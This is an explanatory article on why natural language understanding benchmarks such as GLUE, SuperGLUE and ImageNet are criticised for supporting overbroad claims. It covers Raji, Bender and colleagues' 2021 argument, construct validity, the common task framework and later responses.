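# Why benchmarks of natural language understanding are criticised for overbroad claims

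## Benchmarks, tasks and the question of what a score measures

Natural language understanding (NLU) is the ability of a person or computer system to grasp what a text or utterance means, and also the research area that tries to build this ability into machines. Researchers compare their systems on benchmarks, which are shared tests with fixed problems and a fixed scoring method. They often describe the resulting score as a measure of something much broader, such as "general language understanding". Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset can measure an ability that broad, and that presenting one as if it could leads to false claims.

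A small example of such a gap comes from BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018. In part of its training, the model received two passages and had to decide whether the second came straight after the first in the original text or came from another document. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) added this exercise to get "a model that understands sentence relationships", and they reported in *BERT* that it helped the model answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another.

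A year later, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, tested whether models trained on BERT's exercise could tell if two consecutive passages from the same document were in the right order. The models did no better than chance. In BERT's exercise, the mismatched passages came from different documents and usually differed in topic, so a model could sort the pairs by topic and ignore how one sentence leads to the next. Correct labels therefore supported little more than the claim that a model "can tell whether two passages share a topic", which is much narrower than the claim that it "understands sentence relationships". BERT's exercise was a training step rather than an official benchmark, but most disputes over benchmarks also concern claims that are broader than the task supports.

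### Datasets, tasks and benchmarks

A dataset here is a collection of problems with the answers its makers count as correct. A metric is a rule for turning a system's answers into a score. The simplest is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Raji and colleagues define a benchmark as one or more datasets plus a metric that together represent some task or ability, and that a research community has adopted as its common way of comparing methods. Anyone can open the dataset and recompute the metric, but the claim that they represent an ability has to be supported by argument.

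Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, distinguish a task from a benchmark for it. Their example of a task is answering multiple-choice questions about a passage. Cosmos is a benchmark for that task, and it measures a system's accuracy on a particular sample of passages and questions from English personal narratives. A high score on Cosmos shows that a system answered most of those questions correctly, but not that it would do as well on news reports or contracts. Bowman and Dahl concede that nobody has a general way to prove that a benchmark faithfully measures its task.

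The linguist David Schlangen, in *Language Tasks and Language Games* (2019), defines a language task as a mapping from inputs to outputs, with natural language on at least one side. A task can be described intensionally, in words ("the second sentence is a translation of the first"), or extensionally, as a list of example input-output pairs. The mapping should hold for every pair in the list, but it also covers sentences that nobody has written yet. Many different mappings therefore fit the same finite list, and a system that learns from the pairs may pick up any one of them.

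Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, illustrates the difference between verifying and validating a dataset with an example in which the task is "describe this image" but every picture is of a giraffe, accurately captioned. Verifying this dataset by checking each pair against the task description would reveal no errors. But someone validating it would ask whether the pairs exemplify image description well, and would object that they exemplify giraffe description. There are standard methods for verifying a dataset, while validating one is mostly a matter of argument.

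Suppose a dataset contains statements about pictures, to be marked true or false, and the true statements are exactly the ones that mention giraffes. A model can then score perfectly without seeing the pictures. Something similar happened with visual question answering, where a system answers questions about an image. After the first large dataset for the task appeared in 2015, researchers soon found that models without access to the images performed competitively. In 2017, a team that included two of the original dataset's makers built a less biased replacement. Patterns that yield right answers without the skill being tested, such as topic in BERT's sentence pairs, are called shortcuts.

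A verbal description of a task does not fully determine the correct answers either. Bowman and Dahl give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of US English would say no, they note, but many pedants and regulatory officials have argued for yes. "Decide whether one sentence follows from another" is a good intensional description of the task, but it does not settle this case. Dataset builders have to turn the description into instructions for annotators, and the annotators' interpretation of those instructions determines which answers count as correct. Bowman and Dahl cite a 2019 finding that about a fifth of the examples in several entailment datasets are significantly ambiguous.

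### The common task framework

Competitive benchmarking developed in speech recognition and machine translation after a long shortage of funding. In 1966 a committee under John R. Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, persuaded the US government to stop paying for machine translation research. Three years later Pierce attacked speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal. *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's 2010 obituary of the engineer who did most to repair the damage, quotes the letter: "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." Pierce's more serious complaint was that a typical project built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody learned anything definite from it.

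Jelinek's group at IBM answered this complaint by keeping its training and test material fixed, choosing an automatic metric in advance, and comparing algorithms on the resulting number. In 1986 Charles Wayne took up the idea for a new speech recognition programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and set whole research groups to compete in this way. The method is now called the common task framework. The statistician David Donoho, writing in 2017, lists its ingredients:

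- training data that anyone can obtain, with the right answer attached to each example;
- enrolled competitors, who all try to infer from those data a rule for predicting the answers;
- a scoring referee, who runs each competitor's rule on test data that the competitors never see and reports the score.

For machine translation, IBM's researchers had a digital copy of the Canadian Hansards, government documents in both English and French. DARPA paid the US standards institute, NIST, to prepare the hidden test data and act as referee.

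Many researchers complained at first that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten. They later accepted it, partly because it gave newcomers a well-defined problem and the materials to work on it, and let funders see slow, steady progress even without a finished product. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, report that people who had objected to two tests a year ended up testing their own systems every hour.

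It was fairly easy to tell whether these early benchmarks measured the right thing, because people claimed so little for them. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, prints sample sentences from one narrow domain, Resource Management. A typical one is "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" A speech recogniser has to turn a spoken sentence like that into text. The usual metric counts wrong words, which are what a person dictating to the machine would complain about. Judging such a test means checking whether its recordings resemble the speech the system will be used on, in accent, vocabulary and background noise, and this requires no theory of understanding. Raji and colleagues make the same point about the framework's origins when they say that validating a test of a tightly scoped practical task means checking it against the job people want the computer to do.

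Even then the check could fail. A sentence has many good translations, so the inventors of BLEU, a standard automatic metric for translation, had to show that its scores correlated with human ratings. Church and Hestness also describe "Godfrey's gap", named after a colleague who saw systems do far better in academic competitions than on the real problems of government and industry sponsors. One cause is that competitions usually draw training and test data from the same source, while users later introduce new topics and slang. A sponsor can at least discover this failure by running the system on the sponsor's own data and counting the errors.

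### From practical tasks to constructs

Schlangen separates "product tasks" such as translation and search, which are useful to consumers, from "benchmark tasks", which are valuable only for how well they test an ability and distinguish learners by it. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another is a benchmark task, since few people need a machine to do it. The case for a benchmark task rests on an argument that its proponents usually leave unstated. An agent needs some set of capabilities, C_T, to be good at a task T. Competent speakers of a language have a larger set, C_L. If C_T is part of C_L, then a system that masters T has acquired some of the speakers' capabilities, and the field has moved closer to modelling language use.

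The argument fails if a system can do task T without the capability C_T, as BERT did with its pairs. Schlangen adds that people may be unable to do a task without using the capability, because they would never notice the statistical patterns that a machine can exploit. A test can therefore measure the capability in people without measuring it in machines.

A task may also require only part of a capability. If a test requires a grasp of negation, success might show a general command of negation, or only as much as the test's sentences needed. The narrower reading is always safer, but it supports much weaker conclusions about other tasks. Schlangen found very little explicit work on the link between tasks and capabilities, and no theory of whether or how language competence divides into capabilities.

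Psychologists faced the same problem long before computer scientists did. They call an abstract quality that a test is meant to measure, such as reading comprehension, intelligence or personality, a construct. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so testers infer it from a score. Construct validity is the degree to which the score provides evidence for claims about the construct, a definition that *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies to language model benchmarks.

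Suppose a driving exam is meant to measure the ability to drive safely, which is its construct. The licensing office holds the exam in an empty car park, where every candidate steers around the same cones and a sensor records each cone the car touches. The exam is highly reliable, meaning that a candidate who takes it on Monday and again on Tuesday will get nearly the same mark, whoever the examiner is. But it is a poor measure of safe driving because it includes no traffic, pedestrians or rain. Making the sensor ten times more precise or testing ten thousand more candidates would not make it a better one.

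Strictly speaking, a test is valid or invalid only with respect to a particular claim that somebody wants to base on it. A driving exam that consists of steering around cones at low speed would support a licence that says "can steer around cones at low speed", but not one that says "can drive".

Psychologists have names for several kinds of evidence that bear on such a claim, and these names also apply to benchmarks. Content validity means that a test covers the important parts of its subject, as a driving exam should cover the important parts of driving. Predictive validity means that the results predict later outcomes, such as whether people who pass have fewer accidents. Convergent validity means that the results agree with those of other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity means that they do not track something else instead. A driving exam whose marks varied mainly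 with the candidates' eyesight would lack discriminant validity.

Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a chain from a phenomenon (their word for the construct) to a task, then a metric, and finally a claim. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school mathematics word problems, and the metric gives a point when the final answer exactly matches the stored one. Any step in this chain can fail. A model may reason correctly but lose the point because it writes its answer in an unexpected form, or it may get the point without reasoning because it saw the same problem during training. A claim about "reasoning" that doesn't mention grade-school mathematics goes beyond the phenomenon that the benchmark's makers set out to measure.

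No single test settles whether a benchmark is valid, but a claim of validity has consequences that can be checked. Bowman and Dahl argue that if a benchmark measures its task, any clear improvement on it should carry over to any other sound test of the same task in the same kind of text. Schlangen similarly proposes collecting a second dataset for the same task with a different procedure and checking whether a model trained on the first does well on the second. A model that does well on the first but far worse on the second has probably learned patterns specific to the first dataset rather than the task.

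### From one model per task to one model for all

For a long time, NLU benchmarks supplied both the training examples and the test, so each system was trained on the same benchmark used to test it. Schlangen compares this to a school that prepares its pupils specifically for the test, a practice that would normally undermine the test's value. A score on such a benchmark measures how well a given algorithm can learn from a given dataset, but not how well the resulting system understands language.

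A pretrained language model learns to predict words across a very large body of text before anyone gives it a particular task. BERT, for example, learned to fill in words and parts of words hidden at random. At first, developers still trained ("fine-tuned") a separate copy of the model for each task. Since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they have increasingly used one model for every task, giving it instructions in a written prompt, sometimes with a few worked examples.

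Fine-tuning alone brought large gains. On RACE, a reading test made from English exams for middle-school and high-school pupils in China, the best machine accuracy was 44.1% when the test was introduced in 2017. Lan and colleagues reached 89.4% two years later. In 2020, Schlangen contrasted people, who pick up a new task from a description and a few examples, with models, which needed massive amounts of data. Prompting then removed this contrast, because a prompt is an intensional description of the task that the user can give directly to the model.

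Benchmarks now test systems that already work, and they have also attracted bigger claims. When one model does every task, people want to know how good it is overall. Church and Hestness anticipated this and compared it to the computer market of the late 1980s, when buyers faced so many figures for different applications that an industry group reduced them to a single average speed-up. GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, offered NLU researchers a similar single score. A computer buyer who distrusts the average can look up the figure for the application the business needs, or time the program on the machine, but "general language understanding" has no specific application to check. Raji and colleagues criticise this use of the common task framework, which was built for practical jobs, to measure performance in the abstract.

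## The 2021 argument against general benchmarks

Raji and colleagues took their title from *Grover and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Museum*, a 1974 Sesame Street children's book. Grover, a furry monster, walks through rooms such as "The Tall Hall", "The Carrot Room" and "Things You Find On a Wall". He remarks that he has seen many things but not everything, and wonders where the museum keeps the rest. He then opens a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

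The linguist Emily Bender, one of the five authors, loved the book as a child. She told TechTalks for its December 2021 article *Why we must rethink AI benchmarks* that it came back to her when the group was discussing how people treat benchmarks as full representations of the world. The book's museum is far too small for its name. Its rooms also follow no system, so a museum ten times the size would still be a poor guide to the world.

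A general benchmark, in the authors' sense, is one that its makers present, or other researchers use, as a measure of a broad ability such as language understanding. Their argument against such benchmarks runs roughly as follows:

1. Language understanding is open-ended. People use language in situations that nobody could list in advance.
2. Every dataset is finite and specific. Particular people collected it from particular sources and labelled it from their own point of view.
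3. The makers of general benchmarks did not choose their tasks by consulting a theory of what the ability consists of.
4. Therefore a score on such a benchmark cannot support a claim about language understanding in general.

The paper does not number its premises like this. It makes three charges, about the design of the tasks, the loss of context from data and scores, and the way the research community uses the results. An earlier version, presented at a workshop in 2020, makes the same charges. The main examples are GLUE and its harder successor SuperGLUE for language, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for vision.

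### Limited task design

Raji and colleagues argue that if general benchmarks really tested progress towards a cognitive ability, their makers would have chosen the tasks based on some theory of that ability. Instead, they find that the tasks look more like samples of convenience, made from whatever data was available. An early case is the collection of datasets that the University of California, Irvine, set up in 1987 for machine learning researchers. One of its most popular datasets is Iris, a table of flower measurements from which a program has to work out the species. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff pointed out in 2012 that this task is of no interest to botanists. GLUE's makers found their tasks through an informal survey of colleagues.

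A collection that grows this way has unplanned gaps, such as pragmatics, the part of meaning that depends on the situation. For example, "It's cold in here" can be a request to shut the window. Developers often cite chatbots as a reason for building language models, and chatbots plainly need pragmatics, but neither GLUE nor SuperGLUE had a suitable test for it.

Raji and colleagues also object that these benchmarks mix two problems of very different scope. GLUE's makers wanted to know whether a system could apply what it learned from one language task to another, as people do. Raji and colleagues accept that this question is specific and possibly well defined. But the benchmark also requires common sense and knowledge of the world, as if these were no harder to define than grammar.

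Someone who says "Kim knows the sky is orange" is committed to the sky being orange, but someone who says "Kim believes the sky is orange" is not. Linguists have studied such verbs closely, and a test could cover a good share of them. But inferring "The ice cream melted" from "She left the ice cream in the car all afternoon" depends on facts about ice cream, cars and afternoons rather than on any special feature of English, and there is no list of such facts for a test to cover.

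So the first premise is much more plausible for world knowledge than for linguistic competence, the command of a language's words and constructions. Competence may be bounded enough for a good test to sample it well. The paper comes close to granting this when it praises a diagnostic set within GLUE. The set's makers organised it around well-studied matters such as negation, conditionals and the scope of "and", which at least plausibly cover much of a closed domain. The set also has categories called "common sense" and "world knowledge", which the paper describes as open-ended and ill-defined.

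### Data and scores without their context

The second charge is that people mistake missing context for generality. A dataset without a clear account of its origins can seem to come from nowhere in particular, and a very large one can seem complete. "A large closed problem is not an open problem," Raji and colleagues write in the workshop version.

Raji and colleagues use ImageNet as a parallel case. It contains more than 14 million images, and its creators described it in 2009 as "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world". Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, later spoke of an attempt to map the entire world of objects. The creators took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and searched the web for matching pictures. Raji and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Shankar and colleagues, which found that about 45% of the pictures came from the United States,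 about 1% from China and about 2% from India, although more than a third of the world's people live in China and India. A model could score well on ImageNet and still fail to recognise a bride wearing red, a traditional wedding colour in both countries.

Searches in Hindi would have produced a very different dataset, as the 2021 paper notes. The pictures are also unusual, because people who post photographs online tend to put the object in the middle. The categories are uneven too. The annual ImageNet competition used 1,000 classes, and 90 of them were breeds of dog, which the organisers added to make the test harder, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025).

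The language benchmarks have a similar but less obvious limit. GLUE stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation, but all its material is in English. "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" suggests that "General Linguistic Understanding of English" would have been a more apt name.

Averaging scores over several datasets also ignores how the accuracy needed depends on the task. Wagstaff observed that 80% accuracy might be good enough for sorting irises, but a person deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or more. An average can also hide differences in error rates between groups of people. When Buolamwini and Gebru audited commercial face analysis systems in 2018, they found the highest error rates for women with darker skin, a pattern that the overall accuracy figures had obscured.

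Most of this is an argument for describing benchmarks more accurately. ImageNet holds mostly centred web photographs, many of them from the United States. Someone who knows this can still learn a lot from a score on it if they limit their conclusions accordingly. But a benchmark whose data reflect a particular viewpoint can't be called neutral, which is what the word "general" suggests.

### What people do with the scores

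The third charge concerns the research community and the companies around it. Bender described to TechTalks how a claim grows as people repeat it. The makers of a benchmark call it a test of "visual understanding" when they could have called it a test of sorting photographs from certain websites into a set number of classes. Researchers then tune their systems to the benchmark and report the results in the makers' broad terms. Press offices and journalists pass the results on to readers, who naturally take "understanding" to mean what they do when they see or read something.

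Microsoft took the last step in January 2021, when it announced that its DeBERTa model had passed the human score on SuperGLUE and called this a milestone toward general AI. The workshop version of the paper gives an earlier example. In 2018 Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI cited results including those on ImageNet and GLUE to support the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the flexibility of a human mind, was possible in the short term. His view could be right even if those scores were not evidence for it.

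Raji and colleagues also criticise the kind of science that general benchmarks encourage. A researcher who beats the top score can publish without knowing why the new system won. J. N. Hooker had made the same complaint in 1995 about competitions between algorithms in general, saying that they show which algorithm is better but not why. Raji and colleagues add that a popular benchmark can steer a whole field. In the 1960s, when chess was the favourite test of machine intelligence, researchers concentrated on searching ever deeper through possible moves and neglected other problems and approaches.

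The paper still describes competition on shared benchmarks as incredibly productive for the most part. It says that AlexNet, whose victory in the 2012 ImageNet competition set off the deep learning boom, would not have been possible without ImageNet.

This third charge doesn't support the conclusion in step 4, because how people use a test or what they claim for it doesn't determine whether it is valid. But it does explain why an unsupported claim of generality matters outside academia. In the TechTalks interview, Bender worried that people who believe computers understand language will more readily accept software that screens job applicants or predicts who will commit a crime.

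### What the authors grant, and what they recommend

Raji and colleagues object to how people frame these benchmarks, though they say explicitly that they do not deny the benchmarks' utility. They also set AGI aside and dispute a more ordinary claim, made by many researchers with no interest in building AGI, that the goal of their field is "general-purpose language understanding".

The 2020 version was looser and more colourful. It compared general benchmarks with gross domestic product, which economists first used to estimate specific quantities, such as how much tax a country could raise or how many weapons it could make in wartime. Governments later adopted the figure as a measure of "progress" without defining progress or establishing how the figure related to it. In the same way, people can start by using a benchmark score to compare systems on some tasks and later treat it as a measure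 of how close machines are to understanding.

The paper also compared benchmarks to laboratory fruit flies. Biologists study fruit flies because they are cheap and breed fast, but they don't equate curing a fly with curing a person. The paper argued that researchers should likewise treat benchmarks as places to try things out. It quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who said of computer chess that if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 on racing fruit flies, "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

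The fruit fly comparison can also be used against this argument, because biologists do apply findings from flies to people, and some of these findings hold up. They call this empirical extrapolation and check it case by case. A finding from a narrow benchmark might also apply to language use at large, if researchers checked it in the same way.

The 2021 version drops both comparisons and describes the problem in terms of measurement. The paper examines "construct validity issues", a term that appears in its abstract but not in the workshop version's. This was an improvement, because the claim that a benchmark is like a silly museum is hard to test. If the objection is instead that a score does not support a particular claim about a construct, a defender of the benchmark knows what evidence to produce.

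The paper proposes building benchmarks for concrete tasks of limited scope and describing them as exactly that. For studying broad abilities, it proposes other methods, such as test suites, audits and close analysis of errors. It also points out that a benchmark was originally a mark on a building that showed surveyors where to set up their equipment. Surveyors use such marks to map the land, not to compete with one another.

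A test suite is as finite as any other dataset, so it cannot establish general understanding, but it can provide strong evidence against a claim of general understanding. A claim that a system understands English in general implies that it can handle negation, so a few dozen well-made sentences on which it ignores the word "not" count heavily against the claim. Success on the same sentences would establish only that it handles negation of that kind. Small, targeted tests are therefore good at finding where a general claim fails, and the 2021 paper recommends using them for this purpose.

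### How others have taken the argument

Published responses have mostly been sympathetic. In *AI off the Rails* (2022), Meredith Martin, who studies poetry and directs Princeton's digital humanities centre, responded to a talk that Bender gave about the paper. She found the point about arbitrary categories familiar, observing that an eighteenth-century ballad on a printed sheet and a power ballad by the rock band Journey share little besides the name. She went further than Raji and colleagues by proposing that a machine learning result is meaningless unless it helps to answer a question that somebody outside the field cares about. By that standard, even a well-designed test of negation might be meaningless, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's recommendations. Martin also complained of "the lack of response from the majority of the Machine Learning community".

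Later surveys have repeated the argument more than they have examined it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticisms of AI evaluation, presents it as a finding that many benchmarks do not measure what they claim to measure, and that the problem is worst for claims about universal abilities. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes well beyond the original and describes many benchmarks as "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims". Raji and colleagues took care not to call benchmarks useless. Bender herself has kept to the narrower criticism, saying in The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) that in every case she knew of, the creators of a benchmark had not established what it measures.

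Philosophers and linguists who have cited the paper disagree about how strong its thesis is. Freiesleben and Zezulka take it to say that a benchmark can faithfully represent only a well-specified task, which would rule out general benchmarks altogether. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, reads it as the milder observation that broad claims routinely go beyond what the underlying tasks support. Bowman and Dahl, writing in the same year as Raji and colleagues, blamed the way researchers build benchmarks and hoped that better ones would fix much of the problem.

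The text supports reading the problem either as inherent to general benchmarks or as a result of careless practice. The 2021 version calls these benchmarks ineffective because they are "inherently specific, finite and contextual", which more care could not change. The workshop version states more bluntly that "general benchmarks will always suffer from Grover's problem". But much of the evidence in both versions is about careless practice, which can improve.

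### Whether finiteness is the problem

A polling company that wants to know how a country will vote asks a thousand or so people, and nobody objects that the country has millions of voters. The same reasoning applies to a test of a computer system. Freiesleben and Zezulka set it out in terms of two quantities. The empirical error is the average error on the items in the test:

empirical error = (error on item 1 + error on item 2 + … + error on item n) / n

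A system's expected error is its average error over an endless supply of new items from the same source as the test items. Its error on the test items is a good estimate of this if the system has not learned from those items, they are independent random draws from one source, and there are enough of them.

If a system gets a share p of n such items right, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a system that gets 80% of 1,000 items right, the margin is 2.5 percentage points either way. The formula does not include the size of the population, so the population could be infinite. The second premise, that every dataset is finite, therefore gives the argument very little support by itself. If being finite were enough to invalidate a test, it would invalidate opinion polls and school examinations too.

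A pollster can sample from a list of voters, but a benchmark maker has no such list for "English language understanding". To sample it in the same way, somebody would have to decide what share of the population consists of contracts, jokes, medical notes and family quarrels, and what a reader has to do with each. Different shares would give different scores, and no fact about English determines which shares are right. Benchmark makers could still define a narrower population, such as the questions that customers sent to a particular company last year, and sample from that at random. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling from a defined space of tasks, while about 39% relied at least partly on data that happened to be accessible.

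The argument is stronger when it rests on benchmarks' haphazard sampling and failure to define the population they sample from than when it rests on their size. Without a defined population, a benchmark's makers have no statistical basis for claims about anything beyond the test. If they define one, they can make claims about it, but it will be narrower than "language understanding".

### Evidence from ImageNet

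Besides sampling, a broad claim can be justified by checking how far a benchmark's results generalise, as other researchers have spent years doing for ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide this generalisation into three steps. The first is from the test pictures to more pictures of the same kind, the second is to other image datasets, and the third is to the task of image classification in general.

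The first step of the argument draws on a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues, who rebuilt the ImageNet test by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. The second step draws on another 2019 study, in which Kornblith and colleagues tried 16 ImageNet-trained models on other classification tasks. The models again ranked in almost exactly the same order. But small distortions of the pictures still caused sharp drops in accuracy.

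The third step is largely a matter of argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka doubt that choosing one label per picture captures what it means to classify images, since about a fifth of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label. They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not claims about how accurate any of them is in general.

Raji and colleagues anticipated part of this. In the workshop version of their paper, they concede that performance on very large benchmarks predicts performance on other benchmarks quite well, which they attribute to likely overlap in content. If overlap is the whole explanation, agreement between datasets is little evidence of how models would perform on pictures unlike any of them. But the evidence counts against the idea that researchers can learn nothing from a specific, finite and culturally lopsided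 dataset beyond how models perform on it. It supports a broader claim than "these models did well on these pictures", though one far short of "visual understanding".

### Impossible or only unproven

The third premise, that no theory guided the choice of tasks, is therefore the most important. A tester who has a theory of an ability can argue from a few tasks to many others, because the theory explains why the tasks are related. Critics still object to the lack of such a theory. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) objects that researchers use large composite tests to probe for general intelligence without considering how particular questions relate to it.

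Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes how researchers might do better, using reasoning as his example. They would first draw a nomological network, a map of how an ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities. This map would show which tasks make up reasoning and which other abilities should correlate with it. They would then build a test for each task and check that independently made tests of the same task agree. Next they would combine the results into a reasoning score and compare it with the map's predictions. In people, for instance, reasoning should correlate with working memory and be largely unrelated to emotional intelligence. If the scores didn't match the predictions, either the tests or the map would need revision.

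That last step is a serious difficulty, as Freiesleben admits, because a mismatch does not show which of the two is wrong. He starts from a theory of human abilities, and language models may not be organised in the same way. But the proposal is coherent, and Raji and colleagues do not show that it must fail for language understanding. They themselves write that designers would ideally start from what is known about how people understand language. In the workshop version, they write that the gap between actual and ideal practice illuminates the "infeasibility of true general benchmarks", but the gap is evidence only about current practice and cannot support that conclusion.

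Without such a map, it is hard even to tell when a benchmark has failed. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. They point out that if two "reasoning" benchmarks rank models differently, one of them may be faulty, or both may be sound tests of different things that go by the same name. They also found that benchmarks for different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked the models about as similarly as benchmarks for the same ability did. This fits the complaint that the constructs are vague, although a single broad ability behind all the scores would produce the same pattern.

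Some writers defend the impossibility claim explicitly. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that benchmarks are specific and general intelligence is general, so no set of benchmarks can be enough to demonstrate it. The same reasoning would rule out examinations as evidence of broad abilities in people, since they also consist of specific problems with known answers. Yet some examinations do provide such evidence, because psychologists and teachers know a good deal about which abilities go together in people. Researchers would have to establish the corresponding facts afresh for machines, which is difficult but not logically impossible.

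Reynolds better explains where the real limit lies, using a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. This fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but it fits equally well the odd hypothesis that emeralds are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise.

The rival hypotheses about benchmark results are much less contrived. Suppose a system passes tests in law, mathematics and programming. It may have a general ability, or it may only do well on short, self-contained questions in a familiar layout. Passing a fourth test in the same layout, on medicine, would fit both hypotheses. A test that changed the layout, or required the system to find its own sources, might distinguish between them.

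On this account, researchers can keep broadening their claims as long as they test each extension against the rival explanations that threaten it. They cannot reach a claim about any task in any conditions this way, so the impossibility thesis still holds for "everything in the whole wide world". It does not rule out a valid test of something as broad as the reading comprehension of adult English prose, but researchers could claim to have one only after specifying which prose and which readers' tasks it covers, and then checking that it does.

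## GLUE and SuperGLUE: how the tasks were chosen and averaged

In April 2018, six researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released GLUE, a collection of nine existing datasets of English text, with a website that scored systems on them and ranked them by a single average. By July 2019 the best system had passed estimated human performance on the same tasks. That year the six researchers and two colleagues published SuperGLUE, a harder collection of eight tasks. Raji and colleagues accuse these two language benchmarks of arbitrary task choice and misleading averages.

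### The tasks

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) describe the nine tasks in *GLUE*:

| Task | Input | What the system has to decide | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | One sentence | Whether it is grammatical | Books and articles on linguistic theory |
| SST-2 | One sentence | Whether its sentiment is positive or negative | Film reviews |
| MRPC | Two sentences | Whether they mean the same | Online news |
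| QQP | Two questions | Whether they mean the same | The question-and-answer site Quora |
| STS-B | Two sentences | How similar they are, from 1 to 5 | Headlines, captions and inference datasets |
| MNLI | Two sentences | Whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither | Ten kinds of text, including fiction, speech and government reports |
| QNLI | A question and a sentence | Whether the sentence contains the answer | Wikipedia |
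| RTE | A short text and a sentence | Whether the sentence follows from the text | News and Wikipedia |
| WNLI | Two sentences | Whether the second, which replaces a pronoun with a noun, follows from the first | Fiction |

The last four are inference tasks, but two of them were converted from other kinds of task. QNLI comes from SQuAD, a dataset in which a system has to find the answer to a question within a Wikipedia paragraph. WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Converting them gave every task a similar form but changed what the scores mean. Wang and colleagues warn that a system's WNLI score has no systematic relation to its score on the original puzzles.

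SuperGLUE kept the two hardest GLUE tasks, RTE and the pronoun puzzles, and added six others. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) list them in *SuperGLUE*:

| Task | Input | What the system has to decide | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | A passage and a question | Yes or no | Google queries and Wikipedia |
| CB | A short text and a clause from it | Whether the writer or speaker is committed to the clause being true | The *Wall Street Journal*, British fiction and conversations |
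| COPA | A sentence and two alternatives | Which alternative is its likelier cause or effect | Handwritten, on topics from blogs and a photography encyclopedia |
| MultiRC | A paragraph, a question and several answers | Which of the answers are true | Seven kinds of text, including news, fiction and history |
| ReCoRD | A news article and a statement with a name removed | Which name is missing | CNN and the *Daily Mail* |
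| RTE | As in GLUE | As in GLUE | As in GLUE |
| WiC | Two snippets that share a word | Whether the word has the same sense in both | WordNet, VerbNet and Wiktionary |
| WSC | A sentence with a marked pronoun and noun | Whether the pronoun refers to the noun | Fiction, for the test items |

In one COPA item, the system must choose whether "The sun was rising" or "The grass was cut" is the cause of "My body cast a shadow over the grass". In one WiC item, it must decide whether "board" has the same sense in "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows", and the right answer is that the senses differ.

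One BoolQ item uses the Google query "is barq's root beer a pepsi product". The passage explains that the Coca-Cola Company bottles the drink and never mentions Pepsi. A reader who answers "no" has understood the passage and also knows that Coca-Cola and Pepsi are rival companies. BoolQ counts this as one right answer, with no way to separate command of English from knowledge of soft drinks, and Raji and colleagues object to this mixture.

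### How the makers chose them

Wang and colleagues report in the SuperGLUE paper that they received about 30 task proposals in response to a public call. They filtered these mainly for licensing, format and headroom, which is the room left for systems to improve. Raji and colleagues' 2021 critique mistakenly attributes this process to GLUE, quoting the SuperGLUE paper's phrase about the filters, and describes the call as an informal survey of colleagues. GLUE's makers say they picked established datasets to cover a range of genres, sizes and degrees of difficulty. They wanted more variety than an earlier collection, SentEval, in which many tasks were closely related to sentiment analysis and others were nearly solved.

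The critique also miscounts GLUE's tasks, giving it two similarity and paraphrase tasks when it has three (MRPC, QQP and STS-B).

Neither correction weakens the argument much. Its premise was that no theory of language understanding guided the choice of tasks, and choosing from existing datasets is at least as close to a "sample of convenience" as choosing from proposals would be. The third similarity task is just another sentence-pair task. The correction slightly favours SuperGLUE, because its makers publicly asked for tasks and published their selection criteria. One criterion concerns the construct, requiring tasks to test the ability to understand and reason about English texts, but it doesn't specify how to identify tasks that do so.

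The other criteria were practical, and they limited what SuperGLUE could cover. Every task needed an automatic metric that agreed well with human judgement, which ruled out some tasks that require the system to write text. The makers excluded subjects that need specialist knowledge, such as medical notes. They also rejected QuAC, a set of questions asked in conversation, because its unusual format might have led competitors to build components just for that task. The decision was sensible engineering, but it removed a task in which the meaning of a question depends on what has already been said.

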